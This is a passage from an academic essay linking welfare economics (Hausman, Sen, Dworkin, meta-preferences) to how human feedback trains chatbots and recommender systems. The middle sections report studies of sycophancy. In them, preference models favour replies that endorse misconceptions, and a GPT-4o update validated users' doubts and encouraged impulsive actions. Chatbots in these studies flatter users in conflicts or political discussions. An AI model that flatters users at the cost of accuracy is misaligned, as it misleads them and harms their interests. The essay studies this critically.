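An economist needs some idea of what is good for people to check whether they are competent judges of it. Hausman appeals to platitudes that people accept whatever their theory of welfare, such as "enjoyment makes a life better" and "illness makes it worse." But an economist who already knows what is good for people seems not to need their preferences. Hersch suggests a more charitable reading, in which economists use platitudes in easy cases to learn what kinds of choice people make well. They can then trust similar choices where no platitude applies, such as whether school uniforms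 should be cotton or polyester.

### Why preferences and not something else?

Hersch argues that even on that reading, the evidential view gives economists no reason to use preferences rather than other measures. People can often say accurately how satisfied they are with their lives, so platitudes support surveys of life satisfaction too. We can also use platitudes to spot errors in these surveys. In one experiment, people who had just found a dime on a photocopier reported being much happier with their lives as a whole, but everyone knows that a dime does not improve a life that much.

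The difficulty arises when two measures both look sound but disagree. Hersch describes a study of colonoscopies by Donald Redelmeier and Daniel Kahneman. Patients' later evaluations of the procedure barely correlated with how long it lasted (0.03), but correlated much more strongly (0.67) with the average of the pain at the worst moment and in the last three minutes. A patient may therefore prefer a longer examination that ends gently to a shorter one, even though the longer one involves more pain in total. An economist who goes by preferences would choose the longer examination, while one who adds up pain from moment to moment would choose the shorter. According to Hersch, deciding which is right would require a theory of welfare, which the evidential view was designed to avoid.

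Sarch (2015) argues in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* that Hausman and McPherson still have to show that self-interested preferences are reliable evidence of welfare, or at least the best evidence available. In Pach's reconstruction, the argument depends largely on what "self-interested" means. If it means only that a preference is about oneself, the preference may still be for something harmful. If it means that a preference is for what is good for oneself, nobody can tell whether a preference is self-interested without first knowing what is good for the person who has it.

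Sarch thinks the most promising reading is that people prefer what they judge to be good for them. But their judgements may be mistaken in the same cases as their preferences. A racist who wants an all-white neighbourhood will probably also judge that he would be better off in one. Long interviews or psychological assessments might reveal more about someone's welfare than her willingness to pay, although they cost more. How reliable people's judgements are also depends partly on which theory of welfare is true. If people judge by how things feel and welfare consists of something else, they will be wrong however well informed they are.

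These objections weaken the case for relying on preferences where the conditions hold, but not Hausman's advice against relying on them where the conditions fail. Hersch agrees with that advice and extends it to every other measure.

### A user rates a chatbot's answer

The evidential view applies better to a user who presses a thumbs-up button than to an annotator, who isn't judging what is good for herself. But the user's rating still has to meet the three conditions.

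People often ask a chatbot a question because they do not know the answer, which makes it hard for them to have true beliefs about their options. The person with a cold cannot tell that the friendly answer leaves out a danger, and if only one answer appears, he has nothing to compare it with. Users can judge an answer better when they can check it before rating, for instance by running code or cooking from a recipe. On medical, legal or financial questions, they may not find out for months whether the advice was good, and by then they are unlikely to go back and rate it.

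How well a user can judge a reply depends on its subject. He usually knows better than anyone else whether he wants a quick summary or a patient explanation, so his rating is decent evidence about that. He is a worse judge of his own conduct. People in a quarrel tend to overrate their own side, so someone who asks whether he was right to shout at his brother is badly placed to rate the reply.

The hardest condition for a rating to meet is that the user is choosing for his own good. The woman who chose a flat got the flat, but the user already has his answer when he rates it, and the rating gets him nothing more in that conversation. He may be thanking the chatbot, complaining about a refusal or showing that he enjoyed reading the reply. Choosing between two answers shown side by side is a little closer to an ordinary choice, because he can then use the one he picks.

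Of the three conditions, the ones about beliefs and competence are easier to test, because researchers can compare people's ratings with the facts or with what those people do next.

### When users approve of answers that mislead them

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues studied whether preference data encourage it. They took 15,000 labelled pairs of replies from an Anthropic dataset in which crowd workers talked with a model and chose the more helpful reply. GPT-4 described how the replies in each pair differed, and the researchers fitted a statistical model to see which differences predicted the workers' choices. Whether a reply matched the user's views was among the best predictors.

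They then wrote replies to 266 common misconceptions and scored them with the preference model Anthropic had used in training Claude 2. The model scored a well-written reply that endorsed the misconception above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. When the correction also explained the mistake, the model usually scored it higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the false reply higher 45% of the time. Human raters also chose the truth less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to spot. The raters therefore did worst where they knew least, as the condition about true beliefs would lead us to expect.

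OpenAI ran into this problem with an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become too eager to please. OpenAI reported in May that the model had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Among other changes, the company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in a trial seemed to like it. The company did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings, so the evidence that they contributed is its own assessment.

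Myra Cheng and colleagues have compared users' ratings of AI answers with the answers' effects. In a 2025 preprint, they found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when the users described deceiving or harming others. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot set up to be either flattering or more critical. Those who talked to the flattering one were afterwards more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The version published in *Science* in 2026 reports the same pattern in three experiments with 2,405 participants.

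These experiments measured what people intended to do just after a conversation, not whether they later apologised. Some participants may have been right to stand firm. Even where they were wrong, much of the harm may have fallen on the other person in the quarrel. The ratings alone don't show that the participants themselves were worse off. That conclusion also needs a platitude of the kind Hausman relies on, such as the plausible one that people generally do better when they make up with those close to them.

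Steve Rathje and colleagues found a similar gap in conversations with chatbots about politics. In three experiments in 2025 with 3,285 participants, people preferred chatbots that agreed with them to those that challenged them. Short conversations with the agreeable chatbots made their views more extreme and more certain. Yet participants saw these chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as heavily biased, so they were poor judges of the bias that might have led them to rate the flattering answers lower.

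These results also undercut one of Hausman and McPherson's reasons for trusting preferences over officials, which is that people's errors cancel out. Errors cancel when people err in different directions, but a liking for agreement pushes most raters the same way. Collecting ten times as many ratings would give the reward model a more precise estimate of that bias without removing it.

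## Does a feedback label record what the annotator wants?

The participants in those experiments at least chose the answers they liked, whereas the developer's guidelines may lead an annotator to choose an answer she does not like. Economists have the same difficulty inferring what people want when they choose out of duty.

In *Rational Fools*, Amartya Sen (1977) pointed out that if economists infer utility from choices, as Samuelson's followers do, everyone who chooses consistently maximises her own utility, whether she hoards her money or gives it all away. He wrote that someone with no use for the distinctions between her interests, her welfare, her idea of what should be done and her actual choices "must be a bit of a fool", and he objected that economists expect a single preference ranking to represent all four.

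One ranking cannot do all this, as the man who promised to visit his aunt shows. He would have a better afternoon at home, but he thinks he ought to go, and he goes. A ranking that puts the visit first describes his choice and his sense of duty but gets his welfare wrong, while one that puts staying home first gets his welfare right but predicts the wrong choice.

### Sympathy and commitment

Sen distinguishes two ways concern for others can affect a choice. If knowing that a government tortures prisoners makes you ill, your concern is sympathy, and you are better off when the torture stops. If the knowledge leaves you no worse off, but you think torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, your concern is commitment.

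Sen considers acting on sympathy partly egoistic because a sympathetic person is pleased by other people's pleasure and pained by their pain. Peacock (2019) argues in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy* that a person can feel sympathy without doing anything, for instance when she hears that a friend has recovered. On Peacock's account, she acts on sympathy only if she expects to feel better for helping and would not help otherwise. She need not be trying to make herself as well off as possible, but her choice is still evidence that she expects to gain.

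Suppose £10 of the £40 Anna would pay for the footbridge is for her neighbour's sake. The £10 measures a benefit to Anna if she would enjoy seeing the neighbour spared a long walk, but not if she only thinks she owes it to the neighbour, although she would pay the same amount either way.

Sen illustrates the difference between sympathy and commitment with two boys who find two apples, one large and one small. Boy A tells boy B to choose, and B takes the large one. When A complains that this is unfair, B asks which apple A would have taken. A says the small one, and B replies that A has nothing to complain about, since he got that one. Sen thinks B would be right if A would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, because A would then share B's pleasure in the large one. A's anger suggests that he would have taken the small apple out of commitment and felt the loss.

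The philosopher and economist Geoffrey Brennan doubts that the example shows commitment, as Peacock explains in a later chapter on the apples. A may simply be following a norm, such as the rule that whoever chooses should take the smaller share. He would then be angry because B broke the rule, and we could infer little from his anger about how much he wanted the large apple. Sen gave a clearer case in 1997. A guest at a garden party would be delighted if the host put him in the most comfortable chair, but he will not take it himself. An economist who saw him sit in a hard chair would wrongly conclude that he preferred it.

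Sen first defined commitment as choosing an option that a person believes will leave her worse off than another available option. He then widened the definition to include choices that are best for the person but not made for that reason. His test is whether she would have chosen the same thing even if it had not been best for her. For example, a woman who returns a lost wallet expecting a large reward acts on commitment if she would have returned it without one.

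A committed person may therefore expect her choice to leave her better off, worse off or equally well off, and the choice alone does not show which. Her commitment also need not be admirable. Sen includes loyalty to a class or community as well as universal moral principles, so a gang member who goes to prison rather than name his friends is also acting from commitment.

### Are commitments preferences after all?

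Hausman agrees with Sen that people do not act only for their own good, but disagrees with how Sen uses the word "preference". Hausman takes preferences to be a total ranking, which already includes the promise to the aunt, so he sees no need to say that commitment makes people act against their preferences.

In a 2005 paper on Sen, the philosopher Philip Pettit accepts that commitment can modify a person's goals, as when a woman joins her neighbours' campaign against a motorway and comes to care about its success. He rejects the suggestion that commitment can displace her goals, so that she acts on someone else's goal without adopting it. We make sense of what people do by working out what they are trying to achieve, so if none of the woman's own goals explains her action, Pettit finds it hard to see how she could be acting rationally.

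Sen (2005), in *Why Exactly is Commitment Important for Rationality?*, held that people can follow rules of behaviour that go beyond pursuing their own goals, even unselfish ones. In an example from his 2009 book *The Idea of Justice*, a passenger in a window seat is enjoying the sun when her neighbour asks her to lower the blind so that he can play a computer game. She thinks the game is a waste of time, but she lowers the blind. Sen says that she helps the man pursue his goal without making it hers. Pettit could answer that her own goal was to be considerate. He could probably find a goal of this kind behind any action, but finding it would not show that lowering the blind made her better off.

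On Peacock's reading of Sen, a choice is committed when the person would have made it for a moral reason alone, whatever they expected to gain or lose. Because this depends on the person's reasons, an observer who sees only the choice can't tell whether it was committed.

Sen's point about welfare holds despite these objections. Hausman's definition of preferences includes duty, so choices reveal preferences, but satisfying them may do the person no good. If the definition left duty out, satisfying her preferences would be a better guide to her good, but her choices would no longer reveal them. Hausman accepts this, which is why he treats preferences as evidence of welfare only when people aim at their own good. He and Pettit still dispute how Sen describes committed action, but neither gives economists a way to infer a person's welfare from her choice without knowing why she made it.

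### What developers ask annotators to judge

Developers pay annotators, tell them what to look for and check their work. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, and Long Ouyang and colleagues published part of the contractors' instructions with their 2022 paper on the model. Under those instructions, a helpful output follows the user's intention, uses clear language and does not ramble. It should also suit users outside the United States, for example by not assuming that "the president" means the American one.

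OpenAI told annotators to put helpfulness first when they labelled the training data. For the final evaluation of the models, it told them that truthfulness and harmlessness mattered more than helpfulness in most tasks. They could still put an output first if it was more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the subject was high-stakes, such as medical or legal advice. Suppose a user wants an advert for a face cream, and one output is persuasive but exaggerates while the other is accurate but dull. An annotator who followed both sets of instructions might choose the persuasive advert for training and the accurate one for evaluation, even though what she wanted hadn't changed.

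The instructions come closer to the economist's question in borderline cases, where annotators were to ask themselves which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help them with the task. But an annotator can only imagine the user's situation, and does not have his cold or the tablets in his cupboard.

More recent instructions divide the judgement into parts. For HelpSteer2, a public dataset that Nvidia released in 2024, annotators rated each answer from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. An annotator can give a long answer a high score for verbosity while wishing it were shorter. A developer then decides whether verbosity should raise or lower the answer's overall score, and by how much.

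An annotator who follows instructions only to keep her contract is acting out of self-interest, not commitment in Sen's sense. In *Rational Fools*, Sen argued that supervising people closely enough that self-interest alone would produce good work would be costly and perhaps impossible, so every economic system also relies on people's attitudes to their work. Annotation relies on these attitudes too. Only a conscientious annotator will look up whether two cold remedies share an ingredient when she knows that nobody will check.

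Hausman could say that an annotator who follows the guidelines prefers, all things considered, to click on B. Pettit could say that she has made doing the job properly one of her own goals. Both would be right about her click, but in training, the developer treats that click as a claim about the answers, and she can prefer clicking on B while thinking A is the better answer.

Labels also depend on what annotators believe about the system. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. An annotator who expects the trained car to drive perfectly will choose the cliff road. If the car still makes mistakes after training, her label has taught it to take a road where a mistake is fatal. In an experiment, the researchers shifted people's preferences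 by changing what they believed the system could do. So two annotators who want the same thing from a car can label the same pair of routes differently. According to Dandekar and colleagues, annotators should ideally judge by what the system will be able to do after training, which they can seldom know.

### Three roles for an annotator

If a label does not simply report what the annotator wants, developers need another reason to rely on it. Coyne distinguishes three. Annotators may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider, and the designers can then overrule any label they disagree with. Annotators may instead provide evidence, which gives designers a reason to believe, for example, that an answer is true or that a community would find it offensive. Or annotators may have authority, as representatives of the public, to decide how the system should behave,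 which gives designers a reason to act on the labels even if they still think the annotators are wrong.

Each role calls for different annotators and a different response when they disagree.

| Role | Whom to choose | What to do about disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | People likely to judge as the designers would | Treat it as error, and drop people who differ too often |
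| Giving evidence about facts | People who know the subject | Treat it as a sign that someone is mistaken; a majority verdict may be enough |
| Giving evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Keep the percentages, because the spread of opinion is what the designers want to know |
| Exercising authority | A random and representative group | Settle it by a fair procedure, such as majority rule |

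InstructGPT's annotators mostly had the role of extending the researchers' judgement. Ouyang and colleagues said they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they generally chose annotators who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. Coyne assigns Anthropic's 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant to the evidence model, because Bai and colleagues let crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not select them for agreement. But the researchers also discussed hard cases with the workers in a Slack channel, which Coyne thinks diluted the workers' own judgement.

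Coyne also criticises instructions that leave the annotator's role unclear. An annotator told to make sure that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" may not know whether to apply company policy, her own standards or those of her community. Suppose 100 annotators all enjoy answer A more, and all think that company policy favours answer B. If 60 go by policy and 40 by enjoyment, the labels split 60 to 40 for B, and the reward model learns a score gap of about 0.4. It would learn the same gap if the annotators had all judged by the same standard and disagreed 60 to 40, but here they agree on both enjoyment and policy.

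Clear instructions can also produce agreement. Paul Röttger and colleagues found in 2022 that annotators agreed far more about which tweets were hateful when they followed detailed guidelines than when they gave their own opinions. That agreement is useful to a developer who wants annotators to apply its judgement, but it is mainly evidence that the guidelines are clear, not of what the public finds hateful.

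The authority model is the hardest to find in practice. Coyne does not think a lone annotator has any authority over a developer. A random and representative group might have some, but the developer would probably have to agree to be bound by its decisions, and he notes that developers seldom do so explicitly. One of his examples is "jury learning", a method Mitchell Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022 for tasks such as spotting toxic comments. It predicts how individual annotators would label a comment, and lets the system's builder decide which groups sit on the jury and in what proportions. But the builder can often determine the verdict by choosing the jury, and so seems to keep much of the authority.

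A company could use annotators' supposed authority to avoid blame. Coyne warns that if a company presents labels as the public's decision but still selects and corrects the annotators, it appears to hand over responsibility that it has kept.

Coyne recommends choosing the annotators' role to suit the question. Designers can decide whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral. Whether it has given the right dose of a medicine is a factual matter that requires evidence from people who know. He would let a representative body decide whether the chatbot should take a stance on a political controversy. The answers about cold remedies raise questions of both tone and fact, since the friendly one may have the tone the company wants but leave out the risk of an overdose. Separate labels for tone and safety would show this. Somebody would still have to decide how much each label should count,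 and Coyne accepts that his proposal doesn't settle this.

### Describing something and judging it against a rule

How a developer words a question can change the labels even if annotators answer honestly. In a 2023 paper in *Science Advances*, Aparna Balagopalan and colleagues compared two ways of asking about the same items. They wrote policies like those a school, landlord or website might have, covering clothing, school meals, dogs in flats and online forum comments. Some participants answered questions about an item's features, such as whether a dog looked aggressive, and the researchers counted a violation if the item had a feature that the policy banned. Other participants read the policy and said whether the item broke it.

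The descriptions produced more violations than the judgments about the rule did, whereas the two methods would have given the same violations if people applied rules mechanically. The average difference between the two kinds of label ranged from 8 percentage points for clothing to 20 for dogs. A gap of 20 points can reverse a majority. For example, 60 people in 100 might say that a dog looks aggressive, while only 40 say that it breaks a rule against aggressive dogs.

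The researchers also trained models on each kind of label. Those trained on descriptions were worse at judging violations, and too often flagged violations where people who had read the rule found none. Balagopalan suggested that people are generally more lenient when they judge whether something breaks a rule. They may be allowing for context or considering what will happen to the dog's owner.

These participants judged photographs and comments one at a time, so the size of the gap may be different when annotators compare chatbot answers. But developers face the same choice of wording when they write a rubric. They can ask whether an answer recommends a dose, or whether it breaks the company's policy on medical advice. If they ask for a description and then apply the policy themselves, they lose whatever leniency the annotator would have shown. Either way, the annotator hasn't said which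 answer she would want.

### Preferences about what other people get

When annotators do go by their own preferences, those preferences are usually about what someone else should read. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin called preferences about what other people get "external" and argued in the 1970s that they distort utilitarian calculations. He distinguished them from personal preferences, which concern one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities.

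In one of Dworkin's examples, a town must choose between a swimming pool and a theatre. If 40 people want to swim and 50 want to see plays, the theatre wins. But if 20 people who never swim also favour the pool because they admire athletes, the pool wins by 60 to 50. Dworkin objected that this counts the swimmers twice, once for their own preference and again through people who want them to have what they want. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that each of the 20 admirers still counts only once, and that leaving them out would mean not counting them at all. Hart seems right about the arithmetic, but Dworkin still has reason to worry about the theatregoers, who lose because of what other people think should happen to them.

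Dworkin would exclude external preferences, much as Harsanyi proposed excluding preferences about other people's lives. A developer who did this with annotators' labels would have few left. The problem in RLHF also differs from double counting, because the person who asked about his cold may have no say in which answer counts as better, while the swimmers in Dworkin's town at least have their own votes.

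Leaving out every external preference would also remove labels that a developer should keep. *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook on machine learning from human preferences, calls preferences about what others receive "nosy", such as not wanting others to see bomb-building instructions. An annotator who marks such instructions down has a nosy preference, but her label protects people whom a bomb might kill, and they have a strong personal preference against being killed. If she marks down a comic story because she dislikes swearing, there are no such victims. The label looks the same in both cases, so a developer would have to ask for her reason.

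Sen proved in 1970 that nosy preferences can also make individual freedom conflict with the Pareto principle, the principle that we should choose one outcome over another if everyone prefers it. In his example, Prude and Lewd have one copy of a controversial book. Prude would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd's first choice is for Prude to read it, his second is to read it himself, and his last is for nobody to read it.

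If each man decides about his own reading, Prude's decision ranks "nobody reads it" above "Prude reads it", and Lewd's ranks "Lewd reads it" above "nobody reads it". But both men would rather that Prude read it than Lewd, so the Pareto principle ranks "Prude reads it" above "Lewd reads it". Every outcome therefore ranks below another. The philosopher Robert Nozick replied that people's rights should settle some matters before anyone consults a social ranking. Lewd would then read the book and Prude would not, even though both men would prefer that Prude read it instead of Lewd.

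A company that trains one model for everybody risks letting annotators decide what strangers may read. It can partly follow Nozick by fixing limits that protect other people and letting users choose the rest, such as whether stories may contain swearing. Sen suggested in 1976 that Prude himself might not want his preferences about Lewd's reading to count. An annotator comparing two stories has no way to exclude such a preference. She may find one story distasteful and still think an adult who asked for it should have it, but the form only lets her say which is better.

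## Can people's preferences about their own preferences give a better signal?

The annotator who dislikes a story but thinks adults should be free to read it has two rankings of the same stories and a view about which ranking should count. Similarly, a user may enjoy a chatbot's flattery but wish he didn't.

Sen (1974) proposed in *Choice, Ordering and Morality* that people could rank their own preference rankings. He called the result a meta-ranking and developed the idea in *Rational Fools*. Suppose a woman can spend a £100 bonus on a coat for herself, a dinner with a friend or flood relief. The table shows four of her rankings, of the kinds Sen distinguishes.

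| Ranking | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her interests, leaving out sympathy | Coat | Dinner | Flood relief |
| Her interests, with sympathy | Dinner | Coat | Flood relief |
| What she would actually choose | Dinner | Flood relief | Coat |
| What she thinks morally best | Flood relief | Dinner | Coat |

She enjoys her friend's pleasure, so out of sympathy she ranks the dinner above the coat. Out of commitment, she would also give to flood relief before buying the coat, even though the coat would do her more good. A meta-ranking ranks these rankings against each other. In Sen's illustration, the moral ranking comes first, followed by actual choice, interest with sympathy and isolated interest. Most people fall short of what they think is morally best, and a meta-ranking compares the different ways of falling short.

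People can also order their rankings by a political ideology, by the interests of a class, or by which tastes they would like to have. Sen gives the example of wishing to like vegetarian food more. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012), a blog post, points out that such a wish can affect behaviour, since someone may choose the vegetarian dish while still preferring lamb. But a meta-ranking is evidence of a person's welfare only if she orders the rankings with her own good in mind. If she orders them by morality, it shows what she thinks she ought to want.

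Choices reveal at most what a person would actually choose, so Sen thought economists would also have to ask people about their other rankings. In *Revealed Meta-Preferences*, Silva-Leander (2024) instead looks for versions of Samuelson's consistency axiom that fit Sen's critique.

Asking people about their rankings can give a cardinal measure of welfare, which the tea drinker's purchases could not, if there are enough options and the answers are consistent. For example, a researcher could ask the woman which change would distort the ranking of her interests, including sympathy, less: swapping the dinner with the coat or swapping the coat with flood relief. If she says the former, the dinner and the coat presumably differ less in how much they benefit her than the coat and flood relief do. Sen compares this to police building a likeness by asking a witness which face is more like the suspect's.

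### Acting on preferences one does not have

Sen used the prisoner's dilemma to show how a ranking of preferences could help people. Police hold two suspects in separate cells, and each can confess or stay silent. If only one confesses, that suspect gets the lightest sentence and the other gets the heaviest. In the table, the scores for real preferences follow MacIntosh's *Co-operative Solutions to the Prisoner's Dilemma*, and higher is better. The last column shows the preferences of a player in what Sen called an assurance game.

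| Outcome for one prisoner | Real preferences | Assurance-game preferences |
|---|---|---|
| He confesses, the other stays silent | 4 | 3 |
| Both stay silent | 3 | 4 |
| Both confess | 2 | 2 |
| He stays silent, the other confesses | 1 | 1 |

By his real preferences, each prisoner should confess, whatever the other does. If the other stays silent, confessing gives him 4 instead of 3, and if the other confesses, confessing gives him 2 instead of 1. Both therefore confess and get 2, although both would have got 3 by staying silent.

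Now suppose that both act as if they had assurance-game preferences. Each then prefers to stay silent if the other does, by 4 to 3, but still prefers to confess if the other confesses, by 2 to 1. If each is confident that the other will stay silent, both stay silent and get 3 by their real preferences, compared with the 2 they got by acting on those preferences. Without that confidence, they confess and get 2 as before.

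Sen also considered prisoners who would stay silent whatever the other did. Two of them would reach the better outcome without needing assurance about each other, but one of them paired with an ordinary prisoner would get 1. A morality could rank the preferences of these always-silent prisoners first, the assurance-game preferences second and the prisoners' actual preferences last. Someone who could not live up to the first kind would still have a reason to act on the second.

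An economist who saw both prisoners stay silent would infer that each prefers that outcome to confessing alone, when in fact each would rather confess alone. People often cooperate in laboratory versions of the game too, which some game theorists attributed to players not understanding it. Sen suggested that a player might instead have asked what preferences he would like the other player to have, and then acted on those preferences himself.

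This is harder in large groups. Hammond (2008), in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*, studies many-player versions of the two games, which Sen introduced in 1967. In the assurance version, cooperating is best for a player only if everyone else cooperates, so doubts about a few people can stop everyone from cooperating. A rule that everybody should cooperate may also demand too much. Suppose the best turnout at an election is 60%, and half the population ignores the rule and votes 40% of the time. The other half should then vote 80% of the time, but they can work this out only if they know how the first half behaves.

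### Why should the higher-order preference win?

Philosophers were working on a similar idea. In 1971 Harry Frankfurt described two drug addicts who both crave the drug. One is content with his craving, while the other wants it not to move him to act. Frankfurt called a desire about one's own desires a second-order desire, and argued that the unwilling addict does not take the drug of his own free will. Richard Jeffrey described a smoker who prefers smoking to abstaining but would prefer to prefer abstaining. In Jeffrey's decision theory, people rank propositions, and "I prefer abstaining" is a proposition, so the smoker can rank it without contradicting himself.

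The economist Albert Hirschman brought these ideas together in "Against Parsimony" (1984), which argued that economists had made their theories too simple. He contrasted tastes, which people don't argue about, with values, which they argue about with others and with themselves. He also asked how anyone could tell that a person has a meta-preference. If it always matches her choices, it adds no information beyond them, but if it never affects her choices, an observer may doubt that she means it. Hirschman thought a change in behaviour was the convincing evidence, as when the smoker finally stops.

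In 1975 Gary Watson asked why a second-order desire should have any special authority, since it is only another desire. If the addict's wish to be free of his craving counts for more because it is about the craving, we can ask whether he wants to have that wish, and so on. Frankfurt replied that stopping this series need not be arbitrary, just as someone checking a sum stops when she is sure of the answer, although she could check it again. This explains why a person might stop reflecting, but she can be sure and still be wrong.

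Watson thought the addict's judgement about how to live is what matters. The addict thinks taking the drug is bad, which is a judgement about the drug, not his desires. If Watson is right, developers should ask people what is worth having instead of what they would like to prefer. They would then face Sarch's objection to the evidential view, that people's judgements about their own good may be mistaken in the same cases as their preferences.

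A program that learns higher-order preferences would also need a limit on how many levels it considers. *Learning (meta-)preferences*, a post on an online forum, proposes that an AI should let higher-order preferences override lower ones. For example, a diner orders apple pie instead of blueberry, hears that there is cherry too, and switches to blueberry. Most people would rather not let an extra option change their choice in this way. But a polite guest who takes the second-largest slice of cake is also choosing based on the other options, so the AI needs a third level of preference that endorses this exception. The post stops at four levels because the process might not settle if it went on indefinitely.

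Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) argue in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary one. A man who loves football but mildly wishes he cared less about it still has good reason to keep his season ticket. They add that idealised preferences depend on meta-preferences, because wanting to decide calmly and with full information is itself a preference about preferences. Some people think their true preferences emerge when they are emotional.

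A person may also have learned from others the standard by which he judges his own desires. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery and thinks himself wicked for doing it. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett argued in 1974 that Huck's sympathy was a better guide than the conscience he had acquired from a slave-owning society. Such a standard can also mislead someone about her own good. If a girl's family has taught her that ambition is unbecoming, she may wish she cared less about her studies, and a system that deferred to her meta-ranking would help her give them up.

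### Two selves and one record of behaviour

Most platforms record what people watch, click and buy, but do not ask about their meta-preferences. In 2022 Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan modelled a platform that observes only the joint behaviour of a user's two selves, an impulsive one that takes whatever is tempting and a reflective one that weighs an item against other uses of her time.

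A simplified version of the model shows how engagement can be misleading. A woman opens an app to read her friends' news, which is worth 5 to her reflective self. The app then offers her short videos, one at a time. Each video she watches lowers that value by 1, because her reflective self would rather be doing something else, but with some probability her impulsive self watches it and goes on to the next. If that probability is 50%, she watches one video on average, and the visit is worth 4 to her reflective self. If the app makes the videos more tempting and the probability rises to 80%, she watches four on average, so engagement rises but the value of the visit falls to 1.

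At 90% she watches nine videos on average and the visit is worth −4. If she foresees this, she stops opening the app, and her engagement falls to zero. A platform that tests small changes one at a time may see only steady gains until she leaves. Kleinberg and colleagues stress that even a platform that sincerely wanted to please its users would make this mistake if it took the time they spend as a measure of what they want.

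The model assumes that a person's reflective self is right about what is good for her, which Watson's question puts in doubt. Behaviour cannot settle whether that assumption is true. Franklin and colleagues cite a proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that an observer cannot learn both a person's preferences and how rational she is from her behaviour without assumptions about what she ought to want.

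A user who understands the system might steer it by ignoring what tempts her. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a user whose reflective self decides whether to engage with an item and whose impulsive self decides for how long. Suppose a singer's songs hold a woman's attention for 20 minutes and calm music for 5, but she wants calm music while she works. An algorithm that maximises listening time will keep offering the singer unless she declines the songs more than three times in four. Each time she declines, she misses whatever she would have enjoyed, so declining is worthwhile only if she cares enough about later recommendations. If she doesn't look ahead beyond a critical horizon, her choices end up serving the algorithm's objective.

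Users find it harder to steer the algorithm toward their considered preferences if other users' tastes match the algorithm's goal, because its starting assumptions about each user are based on users in general. Shirali finds that a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click that brings the user no benefit, can greatly reduce how far ahead users must plan. He also applies the model to a therapy chatbot whose affirming replies prolong conversations but delay progress. These results assume idealised users and an algorithm that responds optimally to them, so they show how the problem can arise but not how common it is.

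### What Twitter users said they wanted

Smitha Milli and colleagues compared engagement and stated preferences on Twitter. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users and collected the posts that its engagement-based algorithm ranked highest for each user, along with the latest posts from accounts the user followed. The users rated the posts and said whether they wanted to see more like them.

Of the political posts the algorithm chose, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 38%. Users said the algorithm's political posts made them feel worse about the other side. They slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, but not its political posts. Engagement was therefore a tolerable guide to what users wanted in general, but a poor one for political posts, where anger drew them in.

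The researchers then ranked the same posts by what users said they wanted. The new ranking contained less anger, partisanship and hostility, but it tended to favour posts from the user's own side, which risked reinforcing echo chambers. Users who reject angry posts on reflection may still like to hear from people who share their views. People also prefer chatbots that agree with them. The re-ranking used a small set of posts for each user, so the study does not show how people would behave after months of using such a feed.

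Milli and colleagues asked about posts, but someone can say she wants more celebrity gossip while wishing she didn't. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, want recommender systems to learn about such conflicts. These include a "guilty pleasure", such as a film someone enjoys but wishes he didn't, and a "guilty hatred", such as a dislike of exercise that he regrets. A recommender could tell a user it has inferred that he likes 1970s musicals and ask whether this fits his wider preferences. It could also warn him how an item might change his tastes, much as film classifications warn of violence.

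They expect meta-preferences to be more stable than ordinary ones. A nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing his wish to be healthy. But their paper is a proposal with no experiment, and they concede that a recommender could try to change meta-preferences too.

### Asking people to reflect before they judge

*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) describes a system that helps people think about their preferences before it learns them. In the first of two studies, 21 participants watched a simulated agent gather apples in a small grid shared with three other agents, each with its own orchard. Participants said whether the agent behaved respectfully, and why. A language model then suggested which features they seemed to be using and which others they might consider, and they replied. It also asked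 about an example that was hard for it to classify. The model then used the whole conversation to judge new behaviour on each participant's behalf.

The researchers tested these judgements against labels that each participant gave to other examples. The reflective system scored 68% and a version without the reflective dialogue scored 59%, where guessing would score 50%. In the second study, nine participants decided whom a driverless car should spare in a crash. The reflective system scored 65%, and the version without the dialogue scored 53%.

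Ordinary labels worked better than reflective dialogue in the crash study but worse in the study of respectful behaviour. The researchers trained a small neural network for each participant on 30 of that person's labels. It reached 59% on respectful behaviour and 79% on the crashes, where it did much better than the reflective system, which had seen only six examples. In the crash study, dialogue used fewer examples but took more of participants' time, about 18 minutes on average compared with about 12 for labelling 50 cases. Dialogue seems most useful where people mean different things by the same word, as they did with "respectful".

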